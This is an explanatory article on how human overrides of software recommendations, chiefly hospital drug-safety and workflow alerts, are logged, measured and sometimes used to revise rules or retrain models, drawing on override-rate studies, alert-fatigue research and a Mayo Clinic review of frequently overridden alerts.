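# Do human overrides of AI recommendations change the system?

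## What an override is and how it could change a system

Computer systems now advise people in many kinds of work. Prescribing software warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations, coding assistants propose the next lines of a program, and hospital models flag patients who may be getting sicker. The person who receives the advice can usually **override** it, which means deciding not to follow a recommendation or proceeding despite a warning. Much of this software records overrides, and the record sometimes affects later advice, as a user might reasonably expect.

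Suppose a doctor prescribes the painkiller tramadol for a patient already on sertraline, an antidepressant. The hospital's software displays a warning that the two drugs together can cause serotonin syndrome, a toxic and occasionally fatal excess of serotonin activity. The doctor knows the risk, picks "will monitor as recommended" from a list of reasons, and signs the order. That afternoon the doctor prescribes tramadol for another patient on sertraline, and the same warning appears.

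The override doesn't necessarily mean that anything went wrong. The doctor's reason, *will monitor*, was about how to manage the danger, which is just as real for the next patient. A doctor may even decide to monitor because the warning appeared, in which case the override suggests that the warning worked. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review, lists *will monitor* among the common reasons for overriding interaction warnings, along with "patients have already tolerated this combination" and "clinically irrelevant". Prior tolerance is a fact about one patient, and might justify not showing the warning the next time that patient renews the prescription. "Clinically irrelevant" is a criticism of the warning itself. A count of overrides doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

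### Overrides and the records they leave

A **recommendation** is any output that proposes a decision to a person, such as a dose or a line of code. An **alert** is a recommendation in the form of a warning, usually an unrequested one. A **firing** is a single triggering of an alert, though studies differ on whether to count alerts that never appear on a screen. An override of a robot or vehicle can be a **takeover**, in which a person assumes direct control.

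Deciding whether an override has occurred takes some judgement, because software records orders and clicks but not intentions. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* counts an override of an interaction alert when the physician orders both drugs, and an override of a dose alert when the physician leaves the dose unchanged. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* also counts an override when the same prescription is entered for the same patient within 48 hours, because some physicians appear to comply with an alert and then re-enter the identical prescription. The choice of time window can by itself change the number of overrides counted.

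Some responses are neither acceptances nor overrides. The kidney-disease alert in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* lets a clinician accept a suggested order, override the alert with a reason, or defer it to the patient's next visit. Some clinicians leave an alert untouched.

These details affect the **override rate**, which is the number of overrides divided by the number of recommendations or alerts shown. The override and acceptance rates add up to 100% only if every response is counted as one or the other. For example, *CDS Hooks*, a standard from the health-data standards body HL7, connects medical-record software to outside sources of advice. The advice appears on a "card", and the software can report back that a user accepted or overrode it, but does not report cards that users ignore. Suppose 100 cards appear, and users accept 20, override 50 and ignore 30. The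 override rate over all cards shown is 50%, but the supplier of the advice, which receives only 70 reports, would calculate 50 out of 70, or 71%. Both figures are correct, but they are not comparable because their denominators differ.

An **override log** records what the system recommended, who rejected it, when, and any reason given. *Decision support interventions* (2025), from ONC, the US federal office that certifies medical-record software, sets a minimum for exportable feedback: the intervention, the action taken, the user, any feedback they gave, the date and the location. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) applies this minimum to "evidence-based" interventions, including alerts and warnings that appear during clinical work. An HL7 feedback report contains only an identifier for the card, the outcome and the time, plus an optional reason and free-text comment.

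Neither list requires recording which version of the rule or model produced the advice. A reader could see that doctors dismissed a warning 40 times in March and 10 times in April but not know whether someone narrowed the rule on April 1. To find out, the reader needs a **change log**, the dated record of changes to a system's rules, thresholds, settings or model version. Different organisations often keep the two logs, since a hospital records what its doctors do while an outside company may maintain the model.

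Information from developers may become harder to get in the United States. According to Nonalgorithmic's opinion essay *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a federal rule that the government finalised in October 2026 will end developers' duty to supply certain information about predictive tools in certified record software, including how they plan to maintain and monitor the tools, from December 28. The essay urges hospitals to require these disclosures in their purchase contracts, renew the requirement with every model update, and keep their own record of overridden alerts and reversed outputs.

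### Rules, models and the settings around them

What an override could change depends on what produced the advice. The tramadol warning comes from a **hand-written rule**, in which a person has specified that the system shows the warning when a doctor orders tramadol for a patient who takes sertraline. The rule will keep producing the warning however often doctors override it, unless a person edits the rule or an automatic procedure switches it off.

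ONC defines predictive decision support, by contrast, as technology built on "algorithms or models that derive relationships from training data". A developer might supply the records of many past patients, including which of them developed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A training procedure then adjusts the model's *parameters*, the numbers that determine how much each measurement contributes to the prediction, until the predictions fit those records reasonably well. The developer does not write a separate instruction for every combination of heart rate, temperature and age.

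After training, the developer can fix the model's parameters. This produces a **locked model**, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) glossary defines as one that gives the same output each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. In December 2024, Healthcare Dive described the AI medical devices then on the market as locked. Users can reject every recommendation from such a model without changing its parameters, although the developer can still release a new version.

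Some makers retrain their models on a schedule. **Retraining** means fitting a model again on newer data, which may include people's responses to its earlier output. A periodically retrained model is in effect a series of locked models. Each version stays the same until the next release, so what users do with one version can affect only later ones.

The extreme case is a model that its developer updates continuously from use. The FDA glossary uses the term *continual machine learning* for a model that changes through a defined learning process, so the same input may give different outputs before and after an update. According to the glossary, developers typically implement and validate these changes through a well-defined process, but it doesn't specify how quickly updates must happen. Frequent retraining and continuous updating therefore differ in degree. The interval between updates matters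 because it limits how long anyone has to inspect a new version before people start relying on it.

In all of these cases the model is only one part of the system. A little notation helps to keep the parts separate. Let *x* be the input (the patient's data), *θ* the model's parameters, and *s* everything else that shapes what a person sees, including thresholds, hand-written rules and display settings. The recommendation is then

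*r* = *f*(*x*; *θ*, *s*).

Suppose a sepsis model assigns a patient a risk of 0.62, and the hospital shows an alert for any risk above 0.60. Nurses complain about the number of alerts, and a committee raises the threshold to 0.70. The same patient would no longer trigger an alert. The system has changed through *s*, although *θ* is the same and the model still assigns a risk of 0.62. So a hospital with a locked model can still respond to overrides. Conversely, a developer may retrain a model, altering *θ*, and then choose a new threshold to keep the number of alerts steady, so that staff notice little difference.

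### Four routes from an override to a change

An override could affect later recommendations in broadly four ways, if inaction counts as one of them.

| Route | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | A hospital stores the doctor's reason, and the tramadol warning keeps appearing. |
| People read the record and edit the rules | Rules, thresholds or display settings | A pharmacist notices that doctors always dismiss an interaction warning for the eye-drop form of a drug, and limits the rule to tablets. |
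| Responses enter a later retraining | Model parameters, at the next release | A company refits its hospital-readmission model each year on records that include the alerts nurses dismissed. |
| Responses update the model within hours | Model parameters, in rapid succession | The maker of Cursor, a coding assistant, trains it on suggestions that programmers have recently accepted or rejected. |

A hospital can keep an excellent log of overrides and still have no route by which they could change the system. It may keep the log for audits, or to establish who knew about a risk. Even a log meant for improvement doesn't guarantee it. HL7 describes its feedback channel as the means by which "services learn the outcomes of their recommendations", and calls acceptances and rejections valuable for improving a service. Here "learn" means only that the service receives the information. Support for the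 channel is optional, and a service that receives every rejection can go on returning the same recommendation.

Where people read the log and edit the rules, an override is evidence that a rule may need changing. Someone has to work out why users keep refusing the recommendation and have the authority to change the rule. This is slow and depends on staff time, but a pharmacist can phone the doctors and ask what they meant, which extra logging can't fully replace. The reviewers can also decide that the rule is right and the doctors are wrong.

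A developer who retrains a model has to decide how to treat overrides. The developer could count every dismissed alert as a false alarm and train the model to give similar cases lower scores. Or the developer could ignore the dismissals and train on what later happened to the patients. An override would then matter only indirectly, through the treatment the patient did or did not receive. The developer could also use neither and retrain on data from other hospitals. Regular retraining is therefore weak evidence that overrides change the model.

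When a system is updated within hours, nobody has time to consider rejections one by one. The developer decides in advance how to score responses, for instance by rewarding accepted suggestions and penalising rejected ones, and an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters to raise the expected score. People use their judgement to design the score and check the new version. Each rejection normally has a tiny effect, so substantial changes come from pooling very many of them. If the score is badly chosen, fast updates also spread the resulting errors quickly.

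A system can change through several of these routes at once. A company might retrain its model yearly while each hospital adjusts its own thresholds every few weeks. Some changes don't depend on the override log. For example, a senior surgeon's emailed complaint may get a rule removed faster than a year of recorded dismissals would.

### Three questions about any change

**Learning from overrides** means that past overrides cause a lasting change in what the system recommends for the same input. The definition covers edits by people and changes to a model's parameters, whether or not they improve the recommendations.

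"Lasting" and "same input" exclude changes that can look like learning. When a clinician defers an alert to the next visit, the alert disappears for a while and then returns under the same rule. When a nurse corrects a patient's allergy list and an allergy warning stops, the system is handling a different input in the same way as before. If doctors begin to dismiss fewer warnings because a new group of trainees has arrived, the software may not have changed.

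The most direct way to test whether the system changed is to submit the same cases before and after the overrides and compare the recommendations. For a simple rule, a complete change log can serve instead, because the effect of an edit is clear from reading it.

Whether overrides caused a change depends on what would have happened without them. Suppose doctors dismiss a warning for two years and it then disappears. A hospital committee may have removed it after reading the override log. Or the supplier of the hospital's drug database may have deleted the rule for all its customers after new safety research, without seeing any overrides. The warning disappears after the overrides in both cases, so the order of events can't show which explanation is right. Minutes of the committee's meeting would help, as would a comparison with hospitals where doctors rarely dismissed the warning.

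A lower override rate does not show that a change improved the system, because switching off the rules people override most also lowers the rate. Suppose Rule A fires 800 times in a month and doctors override it 780 times, while Rule B fires 200 times and they override it 120 times. The combined override rate is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. Switching off Rule A lowers the rate to 120 out of 200, or 60%. Doctors then avoid 780 interruptions a month that did not change the order, but they also lose 20 warnings a month that they used to heed. The change may not be worth it if one of those warnings would have prevented a fatal bleed.

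The 780 overrides also need checking, because some overrides are not appropriate. An **appropriate override** is one that independent reviewers judge correct for that case. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, which concerns drug interaction alerts in primary care, classes overrides as inappropriate where the drug combination raised the patient's risk of, for example, seizures or a sharp fall in blood pressure. One reason people dismiss correct warnings is **alert fatigue**, a decline in attention to all alerts after many that were of little use. This is a particular concern in hospitals, where override rates are often high. A system that treated overrides caused by alert fatigue as expert corrections would fully meet the definition of learning from overrides, but it would stop warning doctors about real dangers.

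## Drug-safety alerts in hospitals: what high override rates show

Researchers have counted overrides of drug-safety alerts since at least the 1990s, and they now often report rates above 90%. Such a high rate could mean that the alerts are poor, that doctors ignore good advice, or some of both. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing what happens between a doctor's order and the entry in the override log, and what reviewers find in the patients' charts.

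### From order to reason code

When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks the order against the patient's record and a *knowledge base*, a large set of rules that hospitals commonly buy from a specialist company and then adjust. The Boston-area practices in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* had about 5,000 active rules for drug interactions. A committee had pruned these rules over the years to reduce false alarms. Each one covered a pair of drugs, like the rule for tramadol and sertraline.

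Allergy rules match more loosely. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) describes three kinds of match made by the software at the University of Alabama at Birmingham's hospital. Penicillin ordered for a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy is a "definite" match. Codeine ordered for a patient with a morphine allergy is a "probable" match, because the two drugs belong to the same class. A "possible" match involves less similar drugs that might cross-react, such as the diuretic furosemide and the antibiotic Bactrim. Only 9.7% of the hospital's allergy alerts in 2023 were definite matches.

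The alert the doctor sees next depends on how severe the rule's writers thought the danger was. In the Boston system, a Level 1 alert described a life-threatening interaction, and the doctor could not order the new drug without stopping the other one. A Level 2 alert, such as a warning about tramadol with sertraline or another antidepressant, let the doctor cancel the order or override the alert by choosing a reason from a short list. A Level 3 alert appeared without interrupting the doctor. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) report in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* that alerts a doctor can't bypass are rare in practice, even for severe interactions.

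Some hospitals no longer use pop-up alerts. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) studied a Seoul hospital whose software shows a coloured message under the prescription as the doctor types it. The message disappears if the doctor revises the order as advised. Doctors don't have to click anything, so the researchers inferred an override whenever the order stayed the same. Some doctors who left the order unchanged will have read the message and disagreed, and others may not have noticed it.

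### Override rates across studies

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly and colleagues, 2020) covers 23 observational studies with override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. The lowest rate comes from a teaching hospital and covers six types of alert. For allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts alone, the rate there was 73.3%. According to *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019), a summary from the US government's patient-safety network, AHRQ PSNet, the hospital had nearly 340,000 overrides in three years, but results from its older, in-house software may not carry over to more common record systems.

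More recently, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) reviewed 44 studies in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* and calculated a pooled override rate of 79.8% for interaction alerts, with a 95% confidence interval from 73.0% to 86.7%. The interval expresses uncertainty about the average across studies. The range to expect at a particular hospital is wider, since individual studies reported rates from 55.4% to 95.7%.

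Override rates in large datasets from single organisations or groups of organisations tend to be near the top of that range. Wright and colleagues gathered 3.1 million interaction alerts from ten US organisations in 2016 and found that users overrode 91% of them, although the rate at individual sites varied from 65% to 95% and one site supplied nearly half the alerts. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that physicians at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020. The Alabama hospital's prescribers overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023.

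Lower rates come from quite different settings. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) watched prescribers on three cardiology wards in an English hospital override 69% of 199 alerts. The Seoul doctors overrode 61.9% of 2.7 million. More than half of the Seoul alerts concerned doses and under 3% concerned interactions, so comparing them with American interaction alerts gives only weak evidence that the gentler design lowered the override rate.

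### How reviewers judge an override

To find out how many overrides were appropriate, researchers take a sample of them and read the patients' charts. They write criteria for each type of alert, based on guidelines, published evidence and clinical experience, and revise them until the team agrees. Two reviewers, often pharmacists or physicians, then typically apply the criteria to each case independently and settle disagreements by discussion. In *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018), a study of US intensive care units, the reviewers called an allergy override inappropriate if the patient had a documented immune reaction, had not tolerated the drug since, and was not undergoing desensitisation.

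Reviewers who apply the same criteria usually agree with each other. Poly and colleagues report values between 0.79 and 0.97 for *kappa*, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect. But a high kappa shows only that reviewers apply the same criteria consistently, and criteria differ between teams. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* lists serotonin syndrome as an unacceptable risk, so by its standard a doctor who gives tramadol to patients on sertraline is always wrong, even if the doctor promises to monitor them. Other teams accept "will monitor as recommended" as a sound reason for overriding some alerts.

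Differences of this kind may explain some large gaps between studies. Reviewers in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* judged 68.2% of interaction overrides appropriate, even though they sampled only the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates. Poly and colleagues list 12% as appropriate for another set of outpatient interaction alerts from the same years, 2009 to 2011. Their range for interaction alerts runs from 0% to 95%. The 0% comes from only 15 overrides in the intensive-care study, all with the reason "Inaccurate warning".

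The outpatient study behind the 12% figure is still useful, because its reviewers examined many types of alert in one setting. Clinicians overrode 82,889 of 157,483 alerts, or 52.6%, and the reviewers judged about half of a sample of 600 overrides appropriate. Poly and colleagues give the results by type, including these:

| Type of alert | Override rate | Share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
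|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77.4% | 92% |
| Dose or drug unsuitable for the patient's kidneys | 78.0% | 12% |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's age | 79.0% | 39% |
| Hospital prefers a different drug | 85.0% | 57% |
| Drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% |

Clinicians overrode allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but reviewers faulted far more of the kidney overrides. About 69 of every 100 kidney alerts ended in an override that reviewers faulted, compared with about 6 of every 100 allergy alerts. A committee that used override rates to decide which alerts to switch off would have treated the two alike. The exact percentages call for some caution because the 600 cases were split among eight types of alert, leaving few for each, and the data are about fifteen years old.

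The share of overrides judged appropriate can also change within one hospital. In intensive care units at a Boston hospital, reviewers judged 27% of kidney-alert overrides appropriate in 2009 to 2011 and 87.5% in 2016 to 2017, according to the same review. Between the two studies, the hospital had replaced its own carefully tuned software with a commercial system. About half of the later overrides concerned electrolytes such as potassium, for which the old system had no active kidney alerts. Doctors' judgement could therefore appear to improve because the alerts had become worse.

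Inappropriate overrides can hurt patients. Masud and colleagues cite a sixfold higher risk of harm from medication after inappropriate overrides, although that figure comes from an observational comparison, which can't prove that the overrides caused the harm. But Wright and colleagues point to evidence that harm is rare even when prescribers override the most serious alerts. For drug interactions, only five of the 44 studies in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review assessed what happened to patients.

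### Why one rate has several explanations

If doctors override an alert 95% of the time, the rule may be bad, or it may be sound and the patients exceptions. The intensive-care reviewers found a recorded heparin allergy that set off unnecessary alerts for a potassium drip, because someone had included the saline in a heparin product as part of the allergy. They also found patients on continuous dialysis receiving doses that would have been wrong for anyone else with failing kidneys, and they agreed with the doctors who overrode those alerts.

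A doctor may also override a correct alert inappropriately, either by dismissing it unread or by reading it and misjudging the danger. Fewer alerts might help the doctor who has stopped reading them. The doctor who underestimates a drug interaction needs a clearer explanation of it, and could keep making the same mistake however few alerts the software showed.

It is hard to choose between these explanations even with the Alabama data, which cover 100,000 alerts. Masud and colleagues found that in 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug that set off the alert. In 52% the patient had received it after someone recorded the allergy. Past use doesn't guarantee that a drug is safe, but it strongly suggests that many of these alerts were unnecessary, so the problem so far seems to lie in the rules. The researchers suggest that software could suppress between half and two-thirds of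 the alerts.

But prescribers overrode 98.9% of alerts when the patient had previously received the drug and 98.8% when the researchers found no record of it. The difference would probably be bigger if prescribers had been using the patient's history to decide. They also overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions. Masud and colleagues therefore offer another explanation, that prescribers at the hospital override most interruptive alerts out of habit. Both explanations may be true, since a long run of useless alerts could plausibly create that habit.

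Some of the overrides may not have been prescribing decisions. In 29.1% of them, users gave the reason "Chart Review: No action", which Wright and colleagues put in a category for users who are not ordering a medication. Counting these overrides as rejected advice would overstate how often users received advice they could act on or refuse.

### Testing for alert fatigue

Many studies attribute high override rates to alert fatigue, but few test for it. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that stated a criterion for deciding whether fatigue is present. That review used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. Most of the others reported figures such as alert volume or override rate, and only three gave a rate of inappropriate overrides. A hospital that halved its alerts would therefore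 appear to have reduced fatigue by the usual measure, even if its doctors paid no more attention to the alerts that remained.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) is the most direct attempt to test the idea. It distinguished *cognitive overload*, in which a clinician has too much information and too little time to sort it, from *desensitisation*, in which an alert loses its effect through familiarity. The records came from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from 2010 to mid-2013, and covered about 1.3 million reminders (for vaccines, cancer screening and so on) and 326,000 drug alerts.

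For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder, a relative difference equivalent to an acceptance rate of 14% instead of 20%. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no detectable difference. Limited evidence also showed no detectable effect of familiarity. Acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one of six newly introduced reminders, and that reminder was for flu vaccination, which many patients would have had elsewhere by late in the season.

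Ancker and colleagues read this as support for overload, but a perfectly attentive clinician would also dismiss more repeats, having already dealt with the question at the last visit. After overriding a drug alert once, clinicians overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient, which could reflect either habit or a considered decision. The drug-alert data can't show which explanation is right, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of those alerts to begin with, leaving the acceptance rate almost no room to fall. Ancker and colleagues also cite a randomised study of alerts that asked doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial. The response rate in that study fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, as desensitisation would predict.

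Topaz, Seger and colleagues (2015), in *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts*, found that the override rate for these alerts at two Boston hospitals rose from 85.1% to 89.7% over about a decade, while the number of alerts grew fivefold to 55,048 in 2013. They cited earlier override rates for allergy alerts of about 50% in 1995 and 80% in 2002. The rising rates are consistent with clinicians paying less attention as alerts became more frequent, but opioid prescribing also grew over the same period, and a growing number of patients who had taken the drugs safely would also have pushed up the rate.

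The Seoul hospital's record is shorter and more detailed, running from July 2016 to December 2017. Cha and colleagues found that the override rate began to rise about a year after the hospital introduced the software, by an average of 4.9 percentage points between the first twelve months and the last six. The increase was larger among doctors who received more alerts. Fatigue would be expected to produce this pattern, which appeared even though the software used no pop-ups. But the researchers did not assess whether the overrides were appropriate, and after a year with the system doctors may have learned which alerts were worth following.

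A doctor who reads every alert and one who reads none can have the same override rate, which all these studies miss. In an invented example, two doctors each receive 100 alerts, 10 of which deserve action, and each overrides 90. The first reads every alert and follows 8 of the 10 important ones and 2 of the others. The second reads none and chooses which to override at random, following 1 important alert and 9 unimportant ones.

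Their override rates are identical. Chart reviewers would judge 88 of the first doctor's 90 overrides appropriate (98%), and 81 of the second's (90%). So a doctor who never reads an alert can still get a high appropriateness score, as long as most of the alerts deserve dismissal. The share of important alerts each doctor follows distinguishes them much more clearly, at 80% for the first and 10% for the second. To measure it, reviewers have to examine the alerts that doctors accepted as well as those they overrode.

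Ray and colleagues recommend a similar measure, a significant and sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline. The baseline matters because a doctor who has always misjudged a certain drug interaction isn't suffering from fatigue. They also suggest a simpler check, which is to compare override rates across types of alert. If the rates are similarly high for every type, whatever its relevance, fatigue is a more likely explanation. If they differ, doctors are probably still distinguishing between alerts, though perhaps badly.

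Override rates varied with how closely the drug matched the patient's allergy in the old Boston data, but barely did in the recent Alabama data. In Boston, doctors overrode about 70% of opioid allergy alerts when the prescribed drug exactly matched an allergen with a potentially life-threatening reaction, and 90% when the match was only probable, so they were evidently reading at least part of the alert. In Alabama, the rates for definite, probable and possible matches were all between 98.7% and 99.0%. Inattention is a serious possibility there, but it isn't proven, because uniformly useless alerts would also produce uniformly high override rates.

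Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, surveyed physicians at a Japanese university hospital, and 55% of those who answered said they sometimes dismiss alerts without examining them. Only a quarter of those invited responded, and physicians annoyed by alerts may have been more likely to do so. Still, 76% of respondents called the alerts useful and 39% said one had helped them prevent a serious error, so the group was not generally hostile to alerts.

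The same hospital then removed two types of alert, one for "powerful drugs" and one for prescriptions with seven or more drugs, which together had interrupted doctors about 13,000 times a month. Prescribing of powerful drugs did not jump, and the share of prescriptions with seven or more drugs rose by about half a percentage point. Removing the alerts had so little effect on what doctors prescribed that dismissing them was probably sensible. Takizawa and colleagues did not measure whether doctors read the remaining alerts more carefully, so it is unclear whether the change reduced alert fatigue.

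Timing can also make a dismissal reasonable. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, one clinician described dismissing a request to update a patient's resuscitation status because it appeared when they had opened the chart for another reason. Another clinician had so little faith in the hospital's alerts that they said "there's no fatigue involved there". An override log would probably not show whether a clinician dismissed an alert out of distrust or fatigue.

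### What reason codes reveal and conceal

Reason codes record why a doctor overrode an alert, which should help hospitals improve their alerts. But Wright and colleagues list several purposes hospitals have for collecting the codes, and gathering evidence to improve the alerts is only one of them. A code also documents that the doctor knew of the danger, in case of a later lawsuit, and may save the pharmacist a phone call. Having to justify an override may make the doctor think again. A doctor concerned about the legal record might choose a different code from one who wants to report a faulty rule.

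The lists of override reasons are often poor. The ten US organisations offered between 3 and 100 coded reasons each, and seven included reasons that make no sense for an interaction alert, such as "patient is NOT pregnant". Users chose such reasons about 85,000 times. At the eight sites where giving a reason was optional, users gave one for 8% to 82% of overrides, depending on the site. Alabama physicians told Masud and colleagues informally that clinicians often see an alert coming and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default.

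About 40% of the override reasons that Wright and colleagues collected were "will monitor" or similar phrases, the largest category. It also includes "interaction noted" and "aware of interaction", which don't commit the clinician to any action. The category is this large partly because one organisation required a reason for every override and so supplied two-thirds of all the reasons in the study. But "will monitor as recommended" was also the most common reason in the Medina hospital, at 33%. O'Sullivan and colleagues concluded that such reasons provide little insight into alert fatigue.

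The reasons clinicians give for overriding alerts are not a reliable record of monitoring either. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 121 appropriate overrides in which the clinician had promised to monitor the patient. It searched the charts for the relevant test within a set period, such as three weeks for the clotting test that patients on warfarin need, and found it in 43 cases (35.5%). Some patients may have had tests elsewhere, and some clinicians may have meant to order one and forgotten. Doctors usually have to order the test separately. Only one of Wright and colleagues' ten organisations let doctors order the precaution from within the alert, and only for a few interactions.

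Uninformative codes can also hide good decisions. In 80 overrides from the same Boston sample, clinicians chose "other" without explaining why. Reviewers found a possible justification in the notes for 70 of them, most often that the patient had taken both drugs before. Elsewhere, users overrode an alert with the reason "order this agent, will stop other drug", which means they intended to do what the alert advised, but the log still counted an override. Free-text comments can be more informative, and Mass General Brigham and Vanderbilt have used them to find faulty rules.

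An override marked "Inaccurate warning" criticises the alert directly, but it does not reliably show that the alert should be changed. In the intensive care units that offered this reason, only 22 of 493 clinicians used it, for 268 of 26,501 overrides. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* found that 40 of 48 such overrides were appropriate for allergy alerts and 21 of 30 for dose alerts. None of the 15 for interaction alerts was appropriate, at least under criteria that counted any real risk to the patient, however rare. A hospital that automatically switched off every rule that drew this complaint would have lost some accurate warnings along with the inaccurate ones.

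The complaints had little visible effect. Staff corrected only one of the 48 allergy records during the patients' stay in intensive care, and the hospital did not routinely use the code to adjust its alerts. By contrast, *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a service at UZ Leuven, a Belgian university hospital, in which a pharmacist reviews doctors' reasons for overriding very severe interaction alerts. The pharmacist does this every day except Sunday, and phones the doctor if the risk to the patient may be severe. The pharmacist's own system then mutes that alert for that patient for 14 days. This review checks one patient's treatment but does not change the interaction rule for later patients. At Mayo Clinic and Brigham and Women's Hospital, some rules have stayed in place even though almost everyone overrides them.

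## Mayo Clinic and Brigham: alerts that stay in place though almost everyone overrides them

Only some hospital alerts concern drug interactions and allergies. Others remind nurses to finish paperwork, prompt doctors to check a medication list, or flag a patient who may be suicidal. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) examined these other alerts at Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group with large sites in Minnesota, Arizona and Florida. Mayo has a committee that approves new alerts of this kind and staff who can change existing ones. Even so, a few alerts were being overridden hundreds of thousands of times.

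### Eleven alerts and half the overrides

From January to June 2023, Mayo's record software generated about 51 million alert events, most of which were passive messages or never appeared on a screen. About 3.7 million interrupted what the user was doing, and these came from about 1,500 separate alerts. Eleven alerts produced nearly half of all overrides.

Eight of the eleven held steady over the six months, with an average override rate of 95%, compared with 75% for the other interruptive alerts. The remaining three rose sharply. Al Wahsh and colleagues showed the list to a panel of more than thirty doctors, nurses, pharmacists, managers and technical staff, and asked why each alert was needed and why people overrode it. The panel gave these explanations for the steady eight:

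| Alert | Overrides in six months | Override rate | The panel's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home medications not verified at admission | 299,523 | 99% | Design: it appears if a doctor opens the list before the pharmacist has finished with it |
| Emergency department not on the treatment team | 165,428 | 97% | Design: it appears by accident when an outpatient clinician opens the record |
| Suicidal thoughts (for nurses) | 138,720 | 98% | Design: an old diagnosis such as depression can set it off, whatever the reason for admission, and it offers no action to take |
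| Allergies not verified | 99,166 | 98% | Overlapping workflow: doctors see it before the nurse or pharmacist has done their part |
| Blood transfusion record incomplete | 112,975 | 96% | Regulation: it asks for documentation that staff can't complete during the encounter |
| Early screening for discharge | 103,807 | 86% | Regulation: hospital practice requires an interruption before discharge |
| Nutrition screening at admission | 85,785 | 86% | Regulation |
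| Discharge planning assessment | 46,663 | 86% | Regulation: as for early screening |

Regulation explains half of the alerts but only a third of the overrides. The four alerts that the panel faulted for design or workflow produced about 703,000 of the 1.05 million overrides, and staff acted on them less than 2% of the time. The three alerts with an 86% override rate may be annoying, but staff acted on them about 38,000 times in six months.

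The division between regulation and design isn't clear-cut, however. Mayo files the allergy alert under "meaningful use", the federal programme that paid US hospitals to adopt electronic records, so that alert may also exist because of a government requirement. But a regulation doesn't necessarily require a pop-up. The federal rule on discharge planning, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), requires hospitals to identify "at an early stage of hospitalization" the patients likely to come to harm without a proper plan. Hospitals choose the method, and could give the job to a case manager with a daily list. Accreditors may be stricter, but a hospital that calls an alert "regulatory" has often chosen one of several ways to comply.

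The panel's explanations are informed opinions. Its members covered the top alerts in a single session, working from names, counts and trends, and Al Wahsh and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't supply precise details. Some of the explanations suggest obvious repairs, such as holding back the medication alert until the pharmacist has finished, but Al Wahsh and colleagues describe no repair to any of the eight.

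### What Mayo counted as an override

The researchers counted an override whenever an interruptive alert appeared during a hospital stay and the software recorded no action in response. They left out drug-interaction and drug-allergy alerts, so the Mayo figures aren't directly comparable with those for drug-safety alerts.

This method misses anything a person does outside the alert. A nurse who closes the nutrition alert while giving medication and requests a dietitian an hour later is counted as overriding it. So is a doctor who closes the medication alert because the pharmacist is still working on the list, even though the doctor has nothing to verify yet. If the alert appears five times before someone completes the task, the count could show five overrides without showing that the task was done.

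Comments from another hospital suggest that such cases occur. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports that some primary care doctors at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston typed "done" or "already discussed" when they overrode an alert about blood pressure in kidney disease. One doctor wrote that they were starting the patient on 5 mg with careful monitoring. The log still counted these responses as rejections, although the doctors agreed with the advice at least in part.

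The Mayo count may also leave out some real refusals. Al Wahsh and colleagues define an override as an alert that the user neither accepted nor acknowledged, so a doctor who reads an alert, disagrees and picks a reason from a list may have "acknowledged" it. Most studies of drug alerts would count that as an override. Nobody reviewed patients' charts, so the study can't show how many of the million overrides were appropriate.

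### Rising overrides under an unchanged rule

One of the three alerts that rose sharply concerned infection control. It appears when the record of a patient with a known infection doesn't call for the right isolation precautions, such as masks and gowns for staff. Mayo originally designed it to give infection-control administrators a list of patients to check. Someone later modified it to interrupt nurses and other clinicians as well.

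In April 2023 overrides jumped, and at the peak this one alert accounted for almost a tenth of the hospital's overrides. The expert panel had never come across it. Al Wahsh and colleagues therefore assembled a technical group to inspect how the alert worked and a second group, including clinicians from the worst-affected site, to discuss why people dismissed it. The technical group found no errors in the alert's logic and no changes to it during the study.

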